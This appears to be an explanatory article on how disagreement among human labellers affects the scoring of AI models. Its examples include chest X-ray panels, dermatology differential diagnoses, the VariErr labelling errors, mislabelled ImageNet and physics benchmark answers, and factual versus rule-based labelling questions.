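System A's ten mismatches are probably categorical errors, though a unanimous panel can be wrong. System B's ten are harder to classify, since a later test might show that it was right or wrong every time. A reviewer can use the split results only to decide which mismatches to worry about first.

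Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting results this way whenever experts themselves don't score highly. They suggest that for yes-or-no questions, an overall score below 80% is not enough to judge a model's quality. This is a useful warning about low scores, but System A shows that a score above 80% can also be too little to judge by.

### Why rare conditions lower the F1 score

Accuracy can be flattering when a condition is rare, as with the program that missed 40 of 50 cancerous moles and still scored 96%. Medical studies therefore often report the *F1 score*, which combines two other measures. *Recall* is the share of positive items that the program finds, and *precision* is the share of its positive answers that are correct. F1 is their harmonic mean:

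F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

To see what an expert would score, let *m* be the share of items whose majority label is positive. An expert who matches the majority with probability *p* produces true positives on a share *mp* of all items. Her mismatches, whether false alarms or misses, make up a share 1 − *p*. Putting these into the definition of F1 gives

expected F1 = 2*mp* / (2*mp* + 1 − *p*)

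Suppose a panel's majority vote finds pneumonia in 10 of 100 X-rays, and an expert agrees with the panel on 90% of the positive X-rays and 90% of the negative ones. She finds 9 of the 10 positives, so her recall is 90%. She also says "pneumonia" on 9 of the other 90, so 9 of her 18 positive answers match the panel's, and her precision is 50%. Her accuracy is 90%, but her F1 is 0.64.

The same expert would have an F1 of 0.90 if half the X-rays were positive, and 0.15 if only 1 in 100 were, even though she would read equally well in all of these tests. Comparing F1 scores between groups of items is therefore risky, because a group with a smaller share of positive cases will produce lower scores even if the readers are equally good.

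### Testing the model on chest X-rays

Elangovan and colleagues tested their model on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford Health Care. Five radiologists had independently marked whether each X-ray showed each of nine findings, and their majority vote was the ground truth. Three other radiologists and four AI models (GPT-5.1 and three versions of Gemini) then answered the same questions. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

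The three radiologists were not on the panel, which matters because a panel member's own vote helps decide the majority and would raise her score. A developer who can't afford extra experts can keep the comparison fair in another way. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) describes a test with 78 cases in which each of three dermatologists is scored against the other two. The model is scored against the same two and may name only as many possible diagnoses as the dermatologist being scored did.

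The CheXpert radiologists scored close to what the coin-toss model predicts. Averaged across the findings, their accuracy was 63% where the panel had split 3–2, against a prediction of 60%, and 95% where the panel was unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues set *p* to 0.97 for unanimous items, reasonably assuming that even an easy X-ray will occasionally get a dissenting answer.

The models' scores changed much less for some findings. The clearest example is "support devices", which covers objects such as tubes and pacemakers. The table gives F1, with accuracy in brackets:

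| Panel's vote | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 (98%) | 0.76 (72%) | 0.76 (72%) |
| 4–1 | 105 | 0.93 (90%) | 0.86 (77%) | 0.85 (76%) |
| 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 (67%) | 0.75 (62%) | 0.74 (60%) |
| All | 500 | 0.93 (93%) | 0.78 (72%) | 0.78 (72%) |

When the panel was unanimous, the radiologists scored far higher than the models, with an F1 of 0.98. On the X-rays where the panel split 3–2, the radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72, while the four models averaged about 0.76. Someone who tested only on those 50 X-rays might conclude that the models were slightly better than radiologists at spotting devices.

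That apparent lead is very weak evidence. The panel's majority found a device in 58% of the 50 X-rays, so a program that answered "yes" every time would have an F1 of 0.73. The radiologists also had higher accuracy. With so few X-rays, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so neither lead means much.

The votes here may have split because a wire was hard to see. A patient either has a pacemaker or does not, so the split votes were not necessarily judgement calls.

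Elangovan and colleagues argue that an overall score can hide a model's weakness. Earlier studies had described models as expert-level on CheXpert, with an F1 of 0.60 across five findings, compared with 0.62 for radiologists. But for support devices, the overall accuracies of 93% and 72% already show a large gap, so they are not an example of a hidden weakness.

Their better example is an enlarged heart. Gemini 3's overall F1 was 0.66, almost the same as the radiologists' 0.68. On the X-rays where the panel was unanimous, the model's F1 was only 0.35, against 0.70 for the radiologists. But only six of those 162 X-rays (3.7%) were positive, so the gap is less dramatic than it looks. Measured by accuracy, the radiologists led by 7 points on the unanimous X-rays and by 6 points overall, so splitting the results revealed very little. GPT-5.1 was further behind the radiologists on the 3–2 X-rays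 (10 points) than on the unanimous ones (8 points).

Lung opacity (an area that looks unusually white on the X-ray) allows a fairer comparison because about half the X-rays were positive at every level of agreement. On unanimous X-rays, the radiologists had an F1 of 0.96, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 0.90 and Gemini 3 at 0.89. On the 3–2 X-rays, the radiologists' 0.63 fell between the two models' 0.66 and 0.57. The gap in accuracy shrank from 7 points to 3 or 4. The coin-toss model predicts this pattern, but the effect is modest.

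Larger text datasets give firmer support. In one, MNLI, people read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Four language models scored between 50% and 61% on 1,599 items where five labellers split 3–2, and between 69% and 89% on 5,759 unanimous items. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 11 points on the split items and 20 on the unanimous ones, so a developer choosing between two models would learn more from the unanimous items.

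Elangovan and colleagues also reanalysed about 200,000 mammograms from a screening programme. An AI system was 42 percentage points less accurate than a simulated doctor when the doctors had agreed, and 25 points less accurate when they had not. This is a weaker test because the researchers simulated the doctor by picking from the same labels that decided the ground truth, so the simulated doctor was bound to score 100% when the doctors had agreed.

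Developers can't solve the problem by discarding every item on which the experts disagreed. In the melanoma study, the pathologists all agreed on only 10 of 73 non-invasive (early-stage) melanomas. A test limited to unanimous cases would leave out the other 63, and a high score on it might not show whether a program can recognise early cancer.

### What the coin-toss model leaves out

The model uses the panel's vote to estimate how experts in general would answer, and with a panel of five that estimate is rough. If radiologists were evenly divided about an X-ray, five chosen at random would still all agree 1 time in 16. The X-ray would then go into the group with *p* = 1.0, and half of all competent radiologists would lose a point on it.

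Small panels can also get the majority wrong. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would say that an X-ray shows pneumonia. A majority of a random panel of five would say so only about 68% of the time, and a new radiologist would match the panel's majority about 54% of the time, not 60%. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of *p* improves as more people label each item, but in medicine those labellers are expensive.

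The model also treats experts as interchangeable. A radiologist who is exceptionally good at spotting early pneumonia has the same *p* as everyone else, even though she may disagree with the majority because she is better at the task. Experts also have consistent habits. If one radiologist tends to report anything doubtful, her answers to doubtful X-rays will lean the same way. Scores will then vary more between radiologists than independent coin tosses would suggest, even if the average stays the same.

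Finally, the calculation applies only when the ground truth is a majority vote. Some developers instead use statistical methods that give more weight to labellers who seem more reliable. Elangovan and colleagues leave these methods for future work.

### How a program can outscore every expert

The 86% in the example is the average score for a person who answers like one more member of the panel. A program can score higher by answering like the panel's majority, so a score above 86% doesn't necessarily mean that the program is better than an expert or has cheated.

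On the 20 X-rays where the panel voted 3–2, an expert matches the majority about 12 times because she sometimes sides with the minority. A program trained on thousands of labelled X-rays might learn which answer most radiologists give to each kind of image, and give that answer every time. If that answer matched this panel's majority on all 20, the program could score 100% on the whole test. In practice it would fall short, partly because a small panel's majority is somewhat random.

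Elangovan and colleagues seem to go too far when they write that expected accuracy on such items is 60% for both people and machines. That is true of any labeller who picks the majority label 60% of the time, but a program need not pick it at that rate. They cite simulations by Russell Richie and colleagues in which models reached an F1 of 67% where humans scored 57%, and argue that chance could explain a lead of that size. Chance could explain it in a small test, but not if a program kept its lead over thousands of items.

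Such a program may not be better at diagnosis. Suppose later tests show that the majority was right about 12 of the 20 patients. The program that always matched the majority scores 20 out of 20, but it was wrong about 8 patients. A radiologist who was right about every patient scores 12 out of 20. Accuracy ranks the two in the wrong order here because it measures agreement with the panel's majority.

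The same thing can happen where there are no later tests. A program that always gives the majority's view of whether a joke is offensive will outscore every individual labeller, because each of them sometimes dissents. The program is very good at predicting a vote, which may be what a developer wants, but it would be misleading to advertise it as having better judgement than people.

### When each expert gives several answers

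So far, each expert has given one answer, but dermatologists often give a *differential diagnosis*, a ranked list of conditions that could explain what they see. Turning several lists into one correct answer discards much more information than counting yes-or-no votes does.

*A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) describes a voting procedure for combining three dermatologists' lists of possible conditions. A condition earns more votes the higher it appears on each list. The combined lists were more reproducible than individual dermatologists' lists (0.73 against 0.62), so voting removed some of the noise. Later evaluations kept only the condition with the most votes and treated it as the correct answer.

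Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, examined what that last step does to a program's score. They give the example of a photographed skin growth that six dermatologists assessed:

| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical mole | |
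| 3 | Haemangioma | Ordinary mole, melanoma or bruising | |
| 4 | Haemangioma, melanoma or skin tag | | |
| 5 | Melanoma | | |
| 6 | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Ordinary mole |

In the usual procedure, a first choice earns 1 point, a second choice 1/2 and a third choice 1/3, and tied conditions share the points. Haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, gets 1/2 + 1 + 1/3 + 1 = 2.83 points, which is 33% of the total. Melanoma, a dangerous cancer, gets 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.33 points, or 27%. Haemangioma therefore becomes the ground truth, and melanoma is left out of the evaluation even though five of the six dermatologists listed it.

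Two programs each named three possible conditions for this photograph. Program A named haemangioma and two kinds of mole, and Program B named haemangioma, an ordinary mole and melanoma. Under the usual measure, *top-3 accuracy*, a program is correct if the ground-truth condition is among its three answers, so both programs score full marks. But only Program B's list included a cancer, and a patient would probably think that difference mattered.

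Stutz and colleagues replace the single answer with a range of possible ones. One of their two methods is based on the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a dermatologist's ranking of conditions as if it came from drawing tickets from a bag. Each condition has a share of the tickets, called its *plausibility*. The dermatologist draws a ticket to get a first choice, removes all the tickets for that condition, and draws again for the next.

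Nobody knows what is in the bag, so the method estimates its contents from the six lists. Many different bags could have produced these lists, some more likely than others, and the method samples 1,000 of the likely ones. In each sampled bag, the condition with the most tickets counts as the correct answer, and a program gets a point if it named that condition. The program's *uncertainty-adjusted accuracy* is its average score over all the samples and patients.

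Program A scored 70% on this photograph, because the leading condition in 30% of samples was one it had not named. Program B scored 100%. The second method starts from the vote shares, such as 33% for haemangioma and 27% for melanoma, and varies them at random. It gave Program A 52% and Program B 99%.

The full dataset covered 419 skin conditions and came from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. At least three dermatologists had assessed each case. For at least a quarter of the 1,939 test cases, there was substantial doubt about which condition should come first. A program's top-3 accuracy on the same photographs could differ by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable samples of the ground truth. A reported 2-point improvement might therefore be due only to a lucky choice of ground truth.

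Stutz and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which a program's two or three answers had to match the two or three most plausible conditions exactly. Scores fell sharply, and the ranking of the four programs changed. The programs had often found the most plausible condition but chose the others poorly, which could frighten a patient who saw the list. Other scoring rules would give partial credit for a near match.

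Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk helped only in part. Disagreement within a risk level often doesn't matter, because a patient may not need to know exactly which harmless growth she has. But for many cases the dermatologists' lists contained conditions from more than one level, so a claim such as "95% accurate on high-risk patients" would depend on which patients the developer had decided to call high-risk.

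Stutz and colleagues conclude that standard evaluation tends to overestimate performance, whereas Elangovan and colleagues warn that scores can be deceptively low. These claims are compatible. An expert who reads images well can still get a low score because the panel was split, and a program can get a high score because the evaluation treats a condition that narrowly won the vote as certain.

The adjusted scores are also uncertain. They depend on how much the developer trusts the dermatologists, and there is no agreed way to set that level of trust, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of levels. At the highest level, the adjusted score equals the standard score. The scores also depend on the method, and the two methods gave Program A 70% and 52% for the same photograph. Neither method is guaranteed to produce the true probabilities, even with an unlimited number of dermatologists.

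Both methods also use only the lists, not the photographs, so they can't show whether dermatologists disagreed because the image was unclear or because the instructions were. To investigate, Stutz and colleagues showed some of the most uncertain cases to two other dermatologists. The two blamed missing information or an inconclusive image in most cases, and a labeller's mistake in only a few. This was an informal review by two people, but it suggests that better labellers would not have removed most of the disagreement.

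*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examines skin images that AI programs consistently misclassify. Dermatologists' agreement with the ground-truth label had a kappa of 0.61 on ordinary images but only 0.08 on these difficult ones, barely better than chance. Their agreement with one another fell less, from 0.46 to 0.28. These are different kinds of kappa, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the dermatologists sometimes agreed on an answer that differed from the label. The difficult images may mislead dermatologists and programs in the same way, or some of the labels may be wrong.

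## How can labelling mistakes be told apart from legitimate disagreement?

Suppose three moderators label a comment acceptable and a fourth labels it toxic. If the fourth clicked the wrong button, her label is an *annotation error*, meaning a label given for an invalid reason such as inattention or misread instructions. But she may have recognised a slur that the others didn't know, in which case the split is *human label variation*, meaning different labels given to the same item for valid reasons. A developer who sees only the three-to-one vote can't tell which happened.

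### Asking labellers to defend their answers

One way to find out is to ask the labellers for their reasons and see whether they later stand by them. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, did this with items from MNLI, the dataset in which people decide whether a first sentence (the premise) implies a second (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The procedure had three steps:

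1. Four labellers, who were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the paper's authors, worked separately on the same 500 items. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 explanations.
2. At least a month later, each labeller saw all the labels and explanations for every item, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. Their own explanations were mixed in with the rest.
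3. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation. If even one author stood by an explanation, the label was valid.

One published item is about the price of preprints, which are advertising inserts for newspapers. According to the premise, the price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". The second sentence is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5."

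| Label | Explanation, in brief | Does its author still accept it? | Other labellers who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Five dollars for a piece of newspaper | No | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | The premise gives the lowest price, not the highest | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Neutral | The premise doesn't give a maximum | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | The premise has 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | No | 2 of 3 |

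"Neutral" is valid and "entailment" is an error, and nobody disputes either result. "Contradiction" is also an error under the rule, because the labeller who chose it later rejected it, even though two of the three other labellers found her explanation reasonable. She seems to have been right to change her mind, since a price that can be as low as 5 cents can also be higher. But if the researchers had asked only the other labellers, "contradiction" would have counted as valid.

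The labellers stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations (89%). Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between labellers, was 0.35 for the original labels. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers kept only labels whose explanations the original labeller still accepted, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that at least two of the other three labellers accepted. Part of the rise to 0.69 comes from the filter itself, because removing labels that most colleagues reject tends to leave labels they agree on.

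Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) contained errors that the labellers themselves identified. This figure seems to include every item on which a labeller withdrew an explanation, even if another labeller still defended the same label. Under the stricter rule in step 3, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors, so at most 129 items (26%) contained one.

Much of the disagreement remained after the review. The average item had 1.76 different labels at the start, 1.50 after the labellers reviewed their own explanations, and 1.28 after their colleagues reviewed them. The researchers deliberately drew the items from a collection on which earlier labellers had disagreed, so neither the error rate nor the remaining variation is typical of ordinary datasets.

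### Can labellers judge their own mistakes?

The method depends on labellers' willingness to admit mistakes, which varies widely. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the VariErr data and found that whether a labeller withdrew an explanation depended heavily on who she was and hardly at all on the item. Its estimates imply that a typical labeller would withdraw about 7% of her explanations, while one who was a standard deviation more self-critical would withdraw about 21%. These figures are rough because the data come from only four labellers.

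The difference in how many errors labellers admit seems to come from strictness more than carelessness. When Chew and colleagues modelled all the judgements, including those labellers made of each other's work, the results depended heavily on who was judging an explanation and little on who had written it. A low count of admitted errors may therefore mean only that the labellers were lenient.

Self-review could also lead labellers to reject their own valid labels. They couldn't see one another's names, but they could see how many explanations supported each label. Someone who found herself alone might withdraw a legitimate minority reading, which the method is meant to protect. The labeller who chose "contradiction" for the newspaper item could see two explanations for "neutral", and we can't tell whether she found them convincing or merely felt outnumbered. The researchers could have distinguished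 persuasion from social pressure by asking labellers to review their own explanations before seeing anyone else's.

An experiment with language models suggests that seeing other explanations can lower validity scores even without social pressure. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) had models write explanations for the VariErr items and then score their validity from 0 to 1. Llama-3.3-70B gave its explanations an average of 0.85 when it scored them one at a time, and 0.65 when it saw all its explanations for an item together. Adding explanations by other models barely changed the average (0.64). Other models and people may respond differently.

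Zuo and colleagues also tested whether removing the admitted errors makes the data more useful. They trained two small language models on the VariErr labels, with and without those errors, and measured how well each predicted how 100 people had split over other items. The predictions got worse when the errors were removed, with the measure of mismatch rising from about 0.17 to 0.25 for both models. One might expect the predictions to improve if the removed labels were all mistakes.

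One explanation is that labellers had withdrawn readings that many people share. But the 100 people may have made the same mistakes as the labellers, and a model trained on cleaner labels would then predict their answers less well. Removing labels also leaves more items with a single answer, which trains a model to be confident, and this measure heavily penalises misplaced confidence. The result is a reason to be cautious about deleting withdrawn labels, but it doesn't show that they were valid.

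### Asking the same person twice

Another test is to give someone the same item again once they have had time to forget their answer. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (Bible, Qi and Toyoura, 2026) used this test on webcam images of Mount Fuji. One of the researchers had labelled the mountain's visibility as perfect, clear, cloudy or obscured, and these labels were the reference for checking everyone else's. Three months later, the same researcher relabelled 232 of the images and changed the label on 54% of them.

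Part of this change may be due to different labelling options the second time. The original labels used only the four visibility classes, but 71 of the 232 images did not get one of those classes the second time, presumably because the labeller marked them as unusable. If the 54% includes those 71, the labeller changed the labels of about a third of the other 161.

Most of the changes on those 161 images were small. The two labels were identical or one class apart on 94% of them, and on 89% the labeller stayed on the same side of the line between good visibility (perfect or clear) and poor visibility (cloudy or obscured). Picking classes at random would give 62.5% and 50%. So the labeller was clearly paying attention, and probably wavered over images near the boundary between two classes. Cloud cover varies continuously, but under the written rules people have to distinguish "substantial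 cloud overlap" from a mountain that is mostly hidden.

A program scored against the original labels loses a point if it calls an image obscured when the reference label is cloudy, though the expert who chose that label might have agreed with the program in August. Bible and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for the broader categories alongside accuracy for the exact labels.

The repeat test also gives a baseline for disagreement between people. On the four visibility classes, other labellers matched the reference 49% of the time, while the reference labeller apparently repeated her own answer about two-thirds of the time. The figures come from different sets of images, but they suggest that labellers' inconsistency with themselves explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Some of the rest arises because labellers consistently differ over where a category begins. When the reference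 label was "cloudy", 59% of the other labellers' votes were for "obscured" and only 21% for "cloudy".

When a labeller gives the same image two different answers, a single label from her is weak evidence of her settled view, and even weaker evidence that a program's different answer is wrong. The change alone does not show that either of her answers was wrong, since both may be defensible if the image is borderline. If the image is clear, she may have corrected a slip.

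When two people disagree and each gives the same answer again later, their disagreement is harder to dismiss as inattention. Chew and colleagues give the hypothetical example of two people judging the remark "You're being ridiculous." If each judges it twice, and one calls it offensive both times while the other calls it inoffensive both times, they probably have different standards. Repeating an answer doesn't prove it correct, though, because a labeller who misread the instructions in May may misread them the same way in August. Asking both people for their reasons would help rule that out.

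### How much disagreement about chatbot answers is error?

Developers train chatbots partly on *preference data*, in which people rate or compare answers to the same request. Raters often disagree, but many public datasets either use one rater per answer or merge the ratings into one. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, by Xu, Santosh and Plank, cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Zhang's team found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases purely to annotation error.

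If that estimate is right, treating every disagreement as a mistake would be wrong at least three times out of four. One rater may prefer a short answer and another a thorough one without either having misread anything. But the estimate covers only examples on which raters disagreed. It leaves out those where every rater missed the same factual error, so it isn't an error rate for the whole dataset.

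Any such estimate also depends on someone deciding which reasons are valid. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, point out that this decision is usually circular, because researchers take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective and then use that assumption to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate. Someone who expects preferences to vary will therefore find fewer errors in preference data than someone who expects a right answer. Researchers can avoid this circularity by looking for evidence other than the disagreement itself, such as a labeller's admission that she misread the question.

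### When the answer key is wrong

When the ground truth contains a mistaken label, a program can lose a point for being right. This is especially likely in tests that developers build to be difficult. They often take a large collection of labelled images and keep the ones that existing programs get wrong. Some of those images really are hard to recognise, but others are kept because their labels are wrong.

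In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how often images that many programs all get wrong are mislabelled. The study used 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. People had already rechecked all the labels in two separate projects, and Guo relied mainly on one of them, ReImageNet. A set of 66 programs all failed on 1,892 of the images. The recheck was conclusive for 1,833 of these, and 61% of those had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole collection.

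The arithmetic is the same as for a medical test. Guo writes it as

θ = π*c* / *f*

where θ is the share of the kept images with a wrong label, π is that share in the whole collection, *c* is the proportion of all mislabelled images that are kept, and *f* is the proportion of all images that are kept. Here π is 11.1%, *f* is 3.8% and θ is 61%, so *c* is about 21%. By the same reasoning, fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images were kept. Mislabelled images were rare to begin with, but they were about twelve times as likely to defeat every program.

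Another 26% of the 1,833 images had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a program might have named a different one. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of one object that no program could name, the kind of image that belongs in a hard test.

Published tests have the same problem to varying degrees. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet and given a clear verdict had no correct answer in the key. In ImageNet-A, one person checking blind found that about 10% had none, no higher than for ImageNet as a whole. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear images of single objects from those the programs had failed on, which may explain the difference.

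The best program on ImageNet-Hard lost points for correct answers but also gained points for repeating the answer key's mistakes, so its score was not clearly too low. When Guo added the rechecked answers to the key and kept the old ones, the score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, but this still gave credit for matching wrong labels. When he accepted only objects that people had found in the picture, and left out images with nothing to name, the score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be chance.

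Rechecking labels also introduces errors. The two projects agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images, and the 14% they disagreed on is more than the 11.1% of labels that ReImageNet judged wrong. The main finding holds under both projects, since the other one judged the label wrong for 69% of the images that every program failed.

Answers in physics can be checked more firmly because someone can rework the problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations that a world expert could typically do in about a day or less. An AI agent running GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right.

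Even so, the answer key was incomplete. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two problems that did not specify a convention, so more than one answer was defensible. Chandra and colleagues widened the key to accept the conventions the agents had used. That is fair if each convention is a reasonable reading of the problem, but a key revised after the answers arrive should be checked by a reviewer who would have rejected an unreasonable convention.

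Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to audit six existing tests. They sorted 308 problem cases by cause:

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The question or its official answer was defective | 194 | A question left out a convention, and the two usual choices gave energies that differ by a factor of four |
| The grading software rejected a correct answer | 95 | The model wrote a rope's tension as *P*/(3√6), and the key had the equal expression √6*P*/18 |
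| The model was wrong | 19 | The question asked for the sum of 48, 16 and 128, and the model added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 |

Only 6% of the cases were the model's fault. This is not the model's error rate, because for four of the six tests the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. In those tests, they could not find questions where the model had matched a wrong reference answer, and such questions made a large difference to the ImageNet-Hard scores.

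The selection also affects the corrected scores. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% after the physicists removed 86 of the 202 questions as defective. Removing any 86 questions that the model always fails would raise its score from 47% to about 82%, even if the questions were sound. The higher score is justified if the removed questions were defective, so the result depends almost entirely on the auditors' judgement.

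The stronger evidence comes from CritPt, a set of research problems for which the physicists derived their own answers. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 32% on all 70 problems. On the 56 that the physicists reviewed, it scored 83% against their answers, before they had edited any of the questions. The 14 problems they didn't review are too few to account for the gap, so most of it must come from how the answers were scored.

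### Can software find the mistakes?

Rechecking every label by hand is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict which ones need rechecking. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested several ways of ranking the 878 VariErr labels from most to least likely to be an error. A random list of 100 labels would contain about 15 of the admitted errors. The top 100 contained 46 when ranked by GPT-4, then a leading model, and 47 when ranked by the other labellers' approval. An older method, which flags labels that are hard for a program to learn, found about 24, but unlike GPT-4 it did not use the labellers' explanations.

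Over the whole list, the approval ranking did much better than GPT-4, with an average precision (a score for placing real errors near the top) of 46.5 against 31.3. The best result, 50.4, came from ranking labels by how many people had chosen them and using the older method to break ties. In the later experiment by Zuo and colleagues, the best model scored 26.8. That model judged explanations written by models instead of by the labellers, so its lower score doesn't mean the technology had got worse.

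All of these models are now old. Guo asked two much newer ones, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether ImageNet labels were wrong, and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. On images chosen because other programs had failed on them, a human recheck found that 86% of the rejected labels were wrong, and that the models had caught 68% of the wrong labels. On a random selection of images, these figures fell to 68% and 47%. That is accurate enough to decide which labels a person should check first, but not to delete labels automatically. Guo also tested only labels for objects in pictures, so the results don't show how well the same models would separate errors from valid readings of a sentence.

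### Mistakes that everyone shares

Checks that rely on agreement can't detect a mistake that all the labellers share. If all four labellers had read "as low as 5 or 6 cents" in the newspaper item to mean that preprints always cost 5 or 6 cents, they would all have written "contradiction", accepted their own explanations a month later and accepted one another's. The item would have shown perfect agreement and no errors. Chew and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which two labellers agree because both rely on a shortcut, such as giving too much weight to words that appear in both sentences.

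Models can share mistakes too. GPT-5.6 Sol added the reciprocals instead of the numbers in all four of its attempts at that physics question, so asking it again would only have made the wrong answer look more reliable. One person blindly checked a sample of ImageNet-A and found 14 wrong labels, only one of which both AI judges had flagged.

Catching a shared mistake requires evidence that does not come from the same people or the same kind of system. In physics this can be a new derivation, and in medicine a biopsy. There is no equivalent for a pair of sentences. The nearest substitute is to recruit labellers with different training and backgrounds, who are less likely to have picked up the same shortcut.

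## How does the question put to labellers change what counts as correct?

Labels also depend on what the developer asks. Suppose 20 people look at a photograph of someone in a skirt and say whether the skirt is short. Another 20 say whether the outfit in the same photograph breaks a dress code that bans short skirts. If nothing else in the photograph could break the code, the two questions should have the same answer. But in experiments, people are less likely to say that a rule has been broken than to say that the banned feature is present. Whether a program is wrong to accept the outfit can therefore depend on which question the labellers answered.

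### Judging facts and judging rules

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) measured this gap. They invented four simple rules, each banning three features, and collected 2,000 images or comments to judge under each rule. They recruited 3,373 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them different versions of the job.

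In the factual version, labellers never saw the rule. They answered three yes-or-no questions, such as whether a dog was large, and the researchers counted a violation if a labeller found any of the three features. In the rule version, labellers read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each version.

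| Rule | Banned features | Extra violations from factual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school dress code | A lot of bare skin; text or pictures on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; poorly groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
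| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

The last column gives the average difference in the percentage of labellers whose answers amounted to a violation. A gap of 15 points can reverse a majority label. For example, if 12 of 20 people find that a dog has a banned feature but only 9 of 20 say that it breaks the rule, the ground truth changes from "violation" to "no violation", and a program that admits the dog gains a point instead of losing one.

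Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately. The two versions produced significantly different labels for 37.8% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals on which the factual labellers had disagreed substantially. The labels differed significantly for only 3.5% of the comments, which chance alone could explain, since the test allows a false alarm up to 5% of the time. The evidence for comments, the case closest to real content moderation, is therefore the small average gap across all 2,000.

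The researchers also picked items that arguably had a banned feature. A suit and tie would probably pass under either question, so the gap is likely to be smaller in an ordinary collection of photographs.

### Why factual questions led to harsher judgements

Context might explain the gap, since a person who doesn't know that an outfit is for the office might have a different idea of "high skin exposure". Balagopalan and colleagues therefore ran a third version, in which labellers were told the setting but not the rule. The gap remained, and for meals and dogs the context made no significant difference to the factual labels.

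They also varied whether labellers gave their verdict before or after considering the features, and whether labellers judged "compliance" or "violation". Neither change had a significant effect in the samples they tested.

Some of the gap could come from the way the researchers combined the factual answers. A labeller who answers three questions has three chances to say yes by accident. If she wrongly says yes to each question 10% of the time, independently, she will mark about 27% of harmless items as violations (1 − 0.9³). This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people in the rule version also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

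Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that labellers give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could harm someone. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" merely describes it badly, whereas wrongly finding a violation could cost the owner a home. A little arithmetic shows how this would work. Suppose a labeller wants to keep the expected cost of her mistakes as low as possible. She should find a violation only if her confidence is above

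cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, the threshold is 2/3. A labeller who is 60% confident that a dog counts as large would then answer yes to the factual question but no to the question about the rule.

This explanation is plausible, but Balagopalan acknowledged in MIT's *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations* that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens". One test would be to vary the stakes. If a school bans sugary meals to protect a diabetic pupil, missing a violation is the worse mistake. If the explanation is right, people judging whether a meal breaks the rule would then become stricter than people judging whether it is sugary.

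### Which labels should a program learn from?

Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on either factual labels or rule labels, then tested them on new items using the rule labels as ground truth. The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and raised more false alarms than those trained on rule labels. The loss in accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20% to 40% random noise to the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

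For comments, switching a small language model from factual to rule labels raised its accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the factual labels and switching to a larger model raised it by only 2.1%. These are old models and their scores on comments varied a lot, so the exact figures matter less than the comparison. A developer might therefore improve accuracy with less effort by asking labellers a better question than by improving the model.

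The researchers scored the classifiers against rule labels, which favoured the classifiers trained on rule labels. Scoring this way is reasonable if the program's job is to decide violations as people would. But a landlord might object that the rule bans large dogs, and that labellers who overlook a large dog aren't applying the rule.

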